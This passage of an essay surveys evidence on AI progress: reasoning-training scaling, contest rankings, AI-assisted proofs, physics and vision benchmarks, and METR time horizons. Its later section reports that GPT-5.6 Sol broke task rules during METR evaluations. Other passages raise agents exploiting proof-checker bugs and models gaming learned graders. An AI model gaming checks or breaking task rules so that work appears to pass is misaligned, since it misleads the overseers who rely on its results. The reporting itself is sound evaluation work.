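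Another reader, whom Ord addresses as Jacob, questioned Ord's explanation for the shallow slope, which was that each attempt provides little information. A constant inefficiency only shifts the curve sideways. The curve becomes shallower if training gets less efficient as it goes on, which would happen if attempts grew longer. In DeepSeek-R1's training, the average attempt grew from 500 tokens to about 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of rounds, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many rounds. Jacob thought the effect was real but smaller than Ord had estimated. He guessed that matching 100 times more pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more reasoning training, which would still be very expensive but would no longer require the world's electricity.

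They also disagreed about who would pay. Many subscribers spend less than a dollar a day on AI, and Ord could not imagine them paying $1,000 a day for a better model. The first reader replied that models that can do longer tasks are worth more and would still be cheaper than hiring a person. This argument seems more convincing for companies than for ordinary subscribers, and Ord acknowledged that some industrial users might pay 100 times more.

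Epoch AI's main reply was that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so longer thinking may not stay expensive. It added that the evidence on reasoning training was thin and that the methods had probably become much more efficient since o3. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* made the same point about falling prices with a rough calculation. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, effective compute grows tenfold every 1.6 years without any increase in spending. The post also pointed out that developers had twice found a new way to make progress when an old one was running out.

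The evidence from 2026 counts most heavily against Ord's premise that pretraining had stalled. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly again, and SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that the company has fixed its pretraining problems. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* suggests why such problems are common. A company gets only one or a few attempts at its largest training runs, often on new equipment, and by the time it can do them well, it is already moving to a larger scale.

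Ord's view of compute has held up better. If the compute used for reasoning training in Anthropic's models had kept growing a thousandfold a year from R1's level, it would have passed 10^26 operations within nine months. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than that even including pretraining, yet they still improved a great deal. Ord's rule describes the effect of adding more of the same training, so it predicts progress poorly when the methods are also improving.

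### A curve with a ceiling

OpenAI's charts had no numbers on their compute axes, which is one reason the slopes are hard to interpret. Khatri and colleagues ran their own experiments, using more than 400,000 chip-hours, and found that scores followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems that the model solves after training with compute C. It starts at R0 and approaches a ceiling, A. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. With R0 = 0.3, A = 0.9 and B = 1, the formula gives these scores:

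| Reasoning compute | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| one tenth of Cmid | 0.35 |
| Cmid | 0.60 |
| 10 times Cmid | 0.85 |
| 100 times Cmid | 0.89 |
| 1,000 times Cmid | 0.90 |

A company at Cmid would have gained about 25 percentage points from its last tenfold increase and would gain another 25 from the next, but only 5 from the one after that. Its results up to Cmid would show no sign of this slowdown, because the middle of the curve is almost straight on a logarithmic chart.

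The curve can also be much flatter than in this example. With B = 1, a model needs 16 times the compute to go from 20% to 80% of its possible gain. B would have to be about 0.3 to give Ord's factor of 10,000.

The ceiling depends on the model, training method and set of problems, and developers can raise it. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the ceiling, A, rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also reached a higher ceiling. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly affected how quickly the model got there. Some methods that looked best in short runs did worse in long ones, so a company that picks its method from short runs can end up with a lower ceiling. Scores also flatten because they can't exceed 100%, so a model may keep improving at harder problems after its score on an old test has stopped rising.

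Khatri and colleagues fitted such a curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run and closely predicted the results of the next 50,000, but they measured success on problems of the same kind as the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also tested other subjects. They trained one version of a 14-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family on mathematics alone and another on mathematics and coding, fitted curves to the scores, and then continued training to nearly twice the compute. An S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic chart fitted the early results almost equally well. As training continued, the mathematics-only version stayed closer to the straight line, while the other version flattened out. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but noticeably worse for coding and planning.

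A forecast that extends only to a doubling of compute does not reach far ahead. At fourfold growth a year, a developer doubles its compute in six months, and Ord's comparison involves a factor of 10,000. Cheng and colleagues cite Meta's report of steady logarithmic gains for its Muse Spark model in 2026, but the middle of an S-curve also shows steady gains. Companies with years of private results can presumably predict more than one doubling ahead. Outsiders cannot tell from the published curves how close the leading models are to a ceiling.

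### Does the training add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training teaches a model new ways to solve problems or makes it choose good ones it already had. If it mostly does the latter, pretraining limits how far reasoning training can improve the model.

One test is to give both the original model and the trained one many tries at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and Pass@1024 is the share it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues most often found that training raised Pass@1 and lowered Pass@1024, especially in mathematics. In those cases, the trained model was more reliable, but it never solved some problems that the original model could solve within 1,024 attempts.

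This can happen without the model losing any knowledge. Suppose an unusual method solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 1,000. The model then has a 64% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. If training makes the model use that method a tenth as often, the chance drops to about 10%, while Pass@1 falls too little to notice.

But on BoxNet, a planning task the original Qwen model could rarely do, training on mathematics raised Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues then compared the methods each model used on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question. The original model used an average of 3.24 different methods per question and the trained model 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers. In one coding problem, the original model compared every pair of items in all 16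 answers, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of its 16.

Sixteen samples are too few to prove that this is a new ability, because a method that the original model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in any of them. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a change in how often a model uses its existing methods could produce both the gains and the losses. They do not rule out that larger training runs create new methods. Whether a method is new or just used more often may hardly matter to someone using the model, since a method that turns up once in 1,000 attempts is of little use without an easy way to spot the right answer.

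These experiments are also relevant to Gwern's caveat about far transfer. Training on mathematics always improved mathematics scores, but results on other tests were mixed. On many of them, training on identical problems raised the score of one model and lowered the other's, the two models being Qwen and Google's Gemma. Both are small, and the leading companies train on a much wider range of tasks. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on unfamiliar ARC games may be better evidence of transfer, although outsiders don't know how much of its training resembled those games.

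### Longer problems

Extra thinking helps most on problems with many steps, but errors also accumulate over those steps. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured this in five open models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, using simple tasks of controllable length, such as adding a list of numbers. Each model's chance of success fell roughly exponentially as the list grew, with a characteristic length of about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Ignoring lucky guesses, that gives the smallest model about a 2% chance of adding 100 numbers correctly and the largest about 76%.

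Doubling a model's size multiplied this length by 1.6, so doubling the length took about 2.7 times as many parameters. Larger models did not need fewer tokens for a correct answer. All five models were small by current standards and were trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's answers. An agent with a calculator could also do the sums perfectly. The results are still a useful warning about long tasks in which the model cannot check its intermediate steps.

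### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Users can also increase the amount of thinking by running many copies of a model at once. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success, but somebody then has to find it among the failures. Parallel attempts are therefore most useful in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

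The largest public example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company started several groups of agents on 1 September, using an unreleased model. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and message others in their group. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. It also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours.

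OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. It also switched to a version of the model with more training along the way. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check.

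The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens for this problem. With 10,000 agents, that is 13 million tokens each, or about 41 a second for 88 hours, so they must have been writing almost without a break. OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems. The programmer Simon Willison calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The share for Navier–Stokes is $6.5 million, or $650 per agent. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run, but Axios reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". A fair estimate of the method's cost should probably include the tokens spent on problems the agents did not solve.

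The result can't be credited to the number of agents alone. OpenAI did not report a comparison with 100 or 1,000 agents on the same problem, and the model itself improved during the run. People also chose the problem, decided when to move the agents, and helped pass ideas between groups. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares this role to that of a bumble bee carrying pollen. The run does show that a company can spend millions of dollars on inference for one question and get a result that a cheaper attempt might never have produced. The LessWrong user who replied to Ord had wondered whether a $100,000 query could ever succeed where a $100 one failed, and it now appears that it can, at least in mathematics.

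The costs and benefits are different for ordinary work. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes how Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, ran about 100 copies of Codex on a software project for 30 days. They used 603 billion tokens, and OpenAI covered the $1.3 million bill. That is about $13,000 a month for each copy, or $18 an hour if they ran day and night. An employer could afford that rate for useful work, but would also pay it for failed attempts.

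Chips also limit how widely anyone can use this approach. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic can still grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, but within a few years their growth may depend on how fast manufacturers can make more. At Willison's prices, 1,000 efforts the size of the Navier–Stokes run would cost $6.5 billion, which the industry could afford. A hundred thousand would cost $650 billion, about two-thirds of the nearly $1 trillion that companies now invest in AI each year.

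## On which problems do models match the top few percent of experts?

Reasoning training and longer thinking have raised models' scores most on problems that a program can grade. How those scores rank against experts' scores depends heavily on the choice of experts, problems and working conditions.

### What o3's rank on Codeforces meant

Codeforces is a website where people race to solve programming puzzles. Each contestant has a rating, R, that rises and falls with results. The gap between two ratings gives the chance that contestant A finishes ahead of contestant B:

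P(A ahead of B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In December 2024 OpenAI announced an estimated rating of 2727 for o3, which observers said would rank about 175th in the world. The median gold medallist at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading programming contest for high-school students, was rated 2469. By the rating formula, o3 would finish ahead of that medallist 82% of the time, but ahead of a contestant rated 3000 only 17% of the time.

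OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains how the company obtained a nearly identical rating, 2724, for an early version of o3. It simulated contests from the site's top division that had taken place after the model's training data ended, with the usual tests and time limits. OpenAI put the result at the 99.8th percentile, meaning that 99.8% of the comparison group had a lower rating. If 175th place is the top 0.2%, the group contained about 87,500 people. The same rank gives very different percentiles in other groups:

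| Comparison group | Size | Share of the group below o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional programmers, on contest puzzles | 20 million (assumed) | about 99.99% |
| All rated contestants | about 87,500 | 99.8% |
| The 1,000 best contestants | 1,000 | 82.5% |
| The 200 best contestants | 200 | 12.5% |

The figure for professional programmers is calculated by assuming that for every contestant ahead of o3, ten people who never compete could do as well. It is the figure most favourable to o3 and probably the least useful, because most programmers never practise such puzzles and their employers don't pay them to solve them. OpenAI also tested o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and it solved about 72%. That test is closer to a programmer's job, but it has no human ranking, so o3's percentile can't be calculated. o3 was therefore in the top percentile of people who enter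 programming contests, but at best ordinary among the elite contestants.

Even the group "all contestants" is unclear. OpenAI placed GPT-4o's rating of 808 at the 11th percentile. *CodeElo* (2025) places the same rating at about the 31st, based on the public ratings of all human participants. For a rating of 1258, the two sources' percentiles are within about a point of each other, so the sources presumably differ in which weak or inactive users they count.

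A model's ranking also depends on the contest rules. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 IOI with the same limit as the human contestants, 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, placing at the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold. The type of problem can make a similar difference. According to *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rating of 1838 in the site's educational contests but only 1433 in its second division, where problems usually require more original observations. On the *CodeElo* table, those ratings correspond to above the 93rd percentile and about the 81st.

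### Famous problems in mathematics

In 2026, models began to solve problems that no person had solved. Percentile rankings are meaningless for these problems, so how models and people divided the work is more informative.

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, and it gives the best possible control over how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic had Claude attempt it in August 2026, and Claude failed but improved a related result. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the collaboration. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and found the right setting in which to try them on the real problem. Claude then supplied much of the technical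 argument, including a step that Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Alpöge had prepared for this problem since student days, but had little mastery of some of the advanced theory that the proof needed. The timeline begins with a result that OpenAI had announced only six weeks earlier.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof because experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, the code compiled, it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checking programs accepted it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models had become good at finding bugs in such programs, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing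 a real proof. Two of the programs used on the Riemann proof therefore come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

Mathematicians know that the theorem is true but are still working out why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page working guide written with the help of three AI systems, still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

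OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof with less mathematical guidance during the work than Claude had from Alpöge. But Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, points to earlier human research and a later dispute over the method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. OpenAI proved that a fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge, who also relied heavily on AI, proved the stronger result that this can happen without any outside force.

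The main new idea in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to have come from the model. The conjecture concerns puzzles whose rules fix the value of one variable given the value of another. Its claim is that no efficient method can reliably distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can be satisfied together from puzzles where almost none can (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that P ≠ NP). Researchers had spent two decades working out what it would imply, including that many standard approximation methods are the best possible. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on 6 October. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

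The invariant subspace problem asks whether every transformation of a certain kind maps some smaller part of a space into itself. With complex numbers and finitely many dimensions (two or more), the answer is yes, because every such transformation maps at least one line into itself. The question was still open for Hilbert spaces, which can have infinitely many dimensions, though people had already built counterexamples in less regular kinds of space. In December, an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample for Hilbert spaces, presented in a five-page paper, and the company's researchers confirmed it. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the Spanish-language blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes the result.

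These successes do not establish a success rate, because a company can try many problems and announce only the ones its models solve. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, but comparing a model with mathematicians would also require knowing how many attempts failed. This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argues that people could reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI solved earlier just happened to be easy for it, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance.

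### Calculations in theoretical physics

A test with a fixed set of problems avoids most of this selection. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished problems whose answers nobody could guess or look up. Many contributors changed the conditions of a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem moves a black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four. An author of the original paper took about a day to solve it. Chandra and colleagues estimate that only a few other experts could have solved it before modern AI agents, and that it would have taken them several days.

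GPT-6 Astra, working alone and able to search the web and run code, got 49 of the 50 right for $116, or $2.33 per problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Without web access both solved 46, so they seem to have memorised much of the physics literature. The best freely downloadable model in the test solved 27.

The examiners had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the contributors, they found that the errors were in the human solutions, which agreed with Astra's once corrected. This is the closest the test comes to comparing the model with people, and it favours the model. No physicist attempted the whole set, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that anyone could manage more than a fraction of it. They conclude that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations. That seems fair for problems of this kind, although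 each agent had only one run, and a score of 49 out of 50 is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 90% to more than 99%.

Models score lower on other physics tests. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 43 problems that change the assumptions of a published theory and ask what follows. Without outside material, the models solved between 19% and 74% of the problems. Most solved more with tools, but they still made conceptual errors and left out parts of the argument. PHYRD grades the parts of each solution against a rubric, while TheoPhysEval checks only the final number, so a right answer with a gap in its reasoning would score higher on TheoPhysEval. Low scores can also come from bad grading. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who re-graded answers on leading physics tests found broken evaluations and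 models close to the maximum score.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter standard, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on each of four tries. The same five models averaged 86% by that standard. Claude Fable 5.2, which was not among them, fell from 93% to 74%.

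GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% under the stricter standard. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed only about 70% of the families, because 0.978 to the 16th power is 0.70. It did better because it mostly failed the same few questions every time. Such errors are hard to catch by asking again, since the model will probably give another wrong answer.

These results do not show that the models are worse than ordinary people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several older models had answered wrongly, so the leading models probably make fewer mistakes on easy questions in general. People working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they could get 16 in a row. People and models differ most in where they make errors. In a larger set of candidate questions, people did best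 on pictures and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on pictures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. They mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects.

Harder visual tests show a wider gap, at least for models from earlier in 2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting the separate regions in an image. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 short questions, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people do easily.

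### Why reasoning training produces this pattern

Training a model to reason requires judging every attempt it makes. A program can check a Lean proof or a numerical answer with little computation, but business strategies need human judgement. If a developer trained a model to write them using 768 attempts per round, as in the procedure Khatri and colleagues describe, and an expert took half an hour to judge each attempt, a single round would require 384 hours, or nearly ten working weeks. Two experts might well disagree, too. Developers can train another model to imitate the experts' judgements, but the first model may then learn to score well with the imitation without getting better at strategy. We would therefore expect models to improve fastest where checking is easy and reliable, and by and large they have.

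Some work can be checked more thoroughly than other work. A Lean checker examines every step of a proof, but software tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, and checking a numerical answer doesn't test the reasoning behind it. A legal strategy or a choice of research topic may take years to judge, and even then luck may have decided the outcome.

The visual errors fit this explanation less well, because a program can easily check how many mugs are in a picture. These errors may be partly due to longer thinking doing little for vision. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its strict score on mathematics and step-by-step procedures rose from 55% to 98%, but its score on vision rose only from 67% to 70%. A chain of thought can correct an arithmetic mistake but probably can't recover a half-hidden mug that the model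 failed to register.

This weakness may not last long. Strict vision scores rose from 74% for GPT-6 Astra in September to 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Developers can easily make more pictures with known answers, but they have no comparably simple way to produce verdicts on strategy or taste.

### How far the results generalise

A sceptic can accept every result above and still doubt that models are close to general expertise. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so models could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. Chandra and colleagues, the physicists who ran TheoPhysEval, make a more specific case. Their test covers the kind of problem a physicist reaches only after deciding which questions are worth asking and turning them into calculations.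 In their experience, agents are poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting, and when asked to propose problems, agents dwell on details that a person might find dull. The physicists cannot quantify these impressions but, if accurate, they would help explain why agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough of their own in theoretical physics when the paper appeared in October.

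Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, replies that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That category is large, and people can enlarge it. A company can measure how fast a program runs or simulate a chip before manufacturing it. Chandra and colleagues made their problems easier to test by adding specific values, so that each answer was a number rather than a formula that could be written in many ways. One problem could not be converted and two others turned out to be ambiguous, but a program could grade nearly all of them. PHYRD offers some evidence that such work can also improve a model. A small open model trained with its system for generating physics problems and rubrics improved from 61% to 72% on a separate science test made by OpenAI.

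The reply is most convincing for work like speeding up a program, where a quick test captures most of the work's value. It is weaker where the test covers only the last stage of the work. A model trained on thousands of physics calculations will get better at calculating, but that training doesn't reward it for choosing calculations worth doing. In other fields, a good test exists but is far too slow. Clinical trials can show whether a new drug helps patients, but they can take years, and reasoning training needs thousands of answers. Developers would have to rely on a faster substitute, such as a laboratory measurement or a simulation, and the model would become expert at finding drugs that help patients only to the extent that the substitute predicts what happens in patients.

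## Can the models do an expert's work on their own for hours or days?

Hard problems in mathematics and physics usually come with a clear statement and an answer that someone can check. Much of an expert's work is less clearly defined. A programmer tracking down a fault in a large system may find that each repair exposes another, and cannot know at the start how many there will be. METR, the nonprofit that analysed OpenAI's loss figures, created the time horizon to measure how well agents handle longer work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR explains that it focused on length because agents often seemed to know enough for each step but had trouble stringing many steps together.

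### From timed experts to a single number

METR pays professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, METR counts the task as four hours long. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one task, speeding up a program for testing financial trades, that takes human programmers about eight hours.

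The agent then attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR assumes that the chance of success, P, falls with the length of the task, t, along a logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because P is one half when t equals h. The slope, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives ln(P/(1 − P)) = β × (ln h − ln t), so plotting the log-odds of success against the logarithm of task length gives a straight line.

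Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts at half-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. The left side of the equation is 1.39 for the short tasks and −1.39 for the long ones, a drop of 2.77. The logarithm of task length rises by ln 16, which is also 2.77, so β is 1. The 50% horizon is halfway between the two lengths on the logarithmic scale, at two hours. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 30 minutes. The same curve predicts a 5% chance of success on a 40-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about a minute.

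Real results never lie exactly on a line, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 88 hours that OpenAI's agents spent on the Navier–Stokes problem were a running time, so they cannot be compared with a horizon. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not an even chance on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped only with the last group.

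### From two hours to at least sixteen

The table shows some of the models that held or approached the record, with METR's 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 |
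| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 |

The first three rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision of the task set. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a record time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought that forecast was much too conservative.

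METR first reported a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR then found a mistake in its statistics, an extra term that made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Removing the term in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The table's figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate the correction, so they are probably a little high.

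The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success but only a little over one hour at 80%.

METR found in its first paper that the record had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a factor of about 3.3 a year. For models released since 2023, measured on the newer task set, the doubling time is 131 days, a factor of about 7 a year. Over two years, the slower rate would produce an 11-fold increase and the faster one a 48-fold increase. The interval for the faster rate is 107 to 161 days, or a factor of about 5 to 11 a year.

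Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. On the older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The revision lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, although the two sets shared most of their tasks. Whether the pace itself changed is a separate statistical question.

### Whose hours are these?

METR's human testers are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they start each task without knowing the project. METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and thinks its times probably overstate how long experts would need in their ordinary jobs. For example, if a newcomer would take 12 hours to fix a bug that the program's regular maintainer could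 fix in three, an agent that fixes it saves the maintainer only three hours.

METR records only whether an agent's work passes, and adequate work counts the same as brilliant work, so the horizon doesn't compare agents with top-percentile experts. An agent could in principle reach a horizon of several months while working at the level of a competent contractor. It could also outperform the world's best specialist on one-hour tasks and still have a short horizon.

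METR chose self-contained tasks partly to make the comparison fair, since neither the agents nor the testers could draw on earlier conversations or familiarity with a code base. Real projects involve a lot of both, so the tasks leave out much of what makes an experienced employee valuable.

### Too few long tasks

Measuring a horizon requires tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it passes. METR's revised set has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and none takes longer than about 30 hours. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, too few remain to show where its ability ends. METR therefore warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

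The lengths of those tasks are uncertain too. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and relies on estimates for the others. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares estimates with measured times for tasks that have both, and suggests that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at 16 hours might take four. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20.

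The way the curve is fitted can lower a model's 50% horizon even when its results improve. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which lengthened the 50% horizon and shortened the 80% one. METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data, and most of the reasonable ones also lower the 50% horizons of recent models and raise the 80% ones.

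Excluding tasks with public solutions cut Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, to just over seven hours. Most of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning optimisation tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the model may simply be very good at this type of work.

METR's horizons could also be too low, because its method ignores people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because if every task is really half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves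 but the growth rate stays the same.

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of tasks, finds that horizons double every 4.8 months (about 146 days), close to METR's 131 days. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's 12, but this figure deserves even less trust than METR's because a language model guessed how long the tasks take humans. In both cases I would trust the doubling time well before the horizon itself, as a careful reader of METR's own caveats probably would.

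Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model's horizon could therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth after GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, may have come from crossing this easier range. But o3 was already well past it, and the record horizon still rose about sixfold in the ten months from o3 to Opus 4.6.

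Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so paying one person to do a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for several weeks to do one.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of rule-breaking

METR ran into another difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. The model broke the rules of the tasks more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. Scoring those attempts in different ways gave very different results:

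| How METR scores rule-breaking attempts | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not meaningful |

The estimates are so far apart because the rule-breaking affected several of the long tasks, which have the most influence on the result. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data for some of those tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, which is too high to be useful.

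METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

For someone who wants to use the model, 11.3 hours seems the most relevant figure, since an agent that reaches its target by ignoring the instructions has not done the job. That figure may still underestimate what the model can do, because GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved some of the same tasks without breaking the rules, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model breaks them. Rule-breaking also matters in everyday use, because a busy manager might see only that the tests had passed and miss the kind of violations METR's reviewers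 were looking for.

### Passing the tests and doing the job

Agents can also pass a test without finishing the work even when they follow the rules. METR's first paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Later work found that their performance dropped substantially when people graded the whole result instead of a program.

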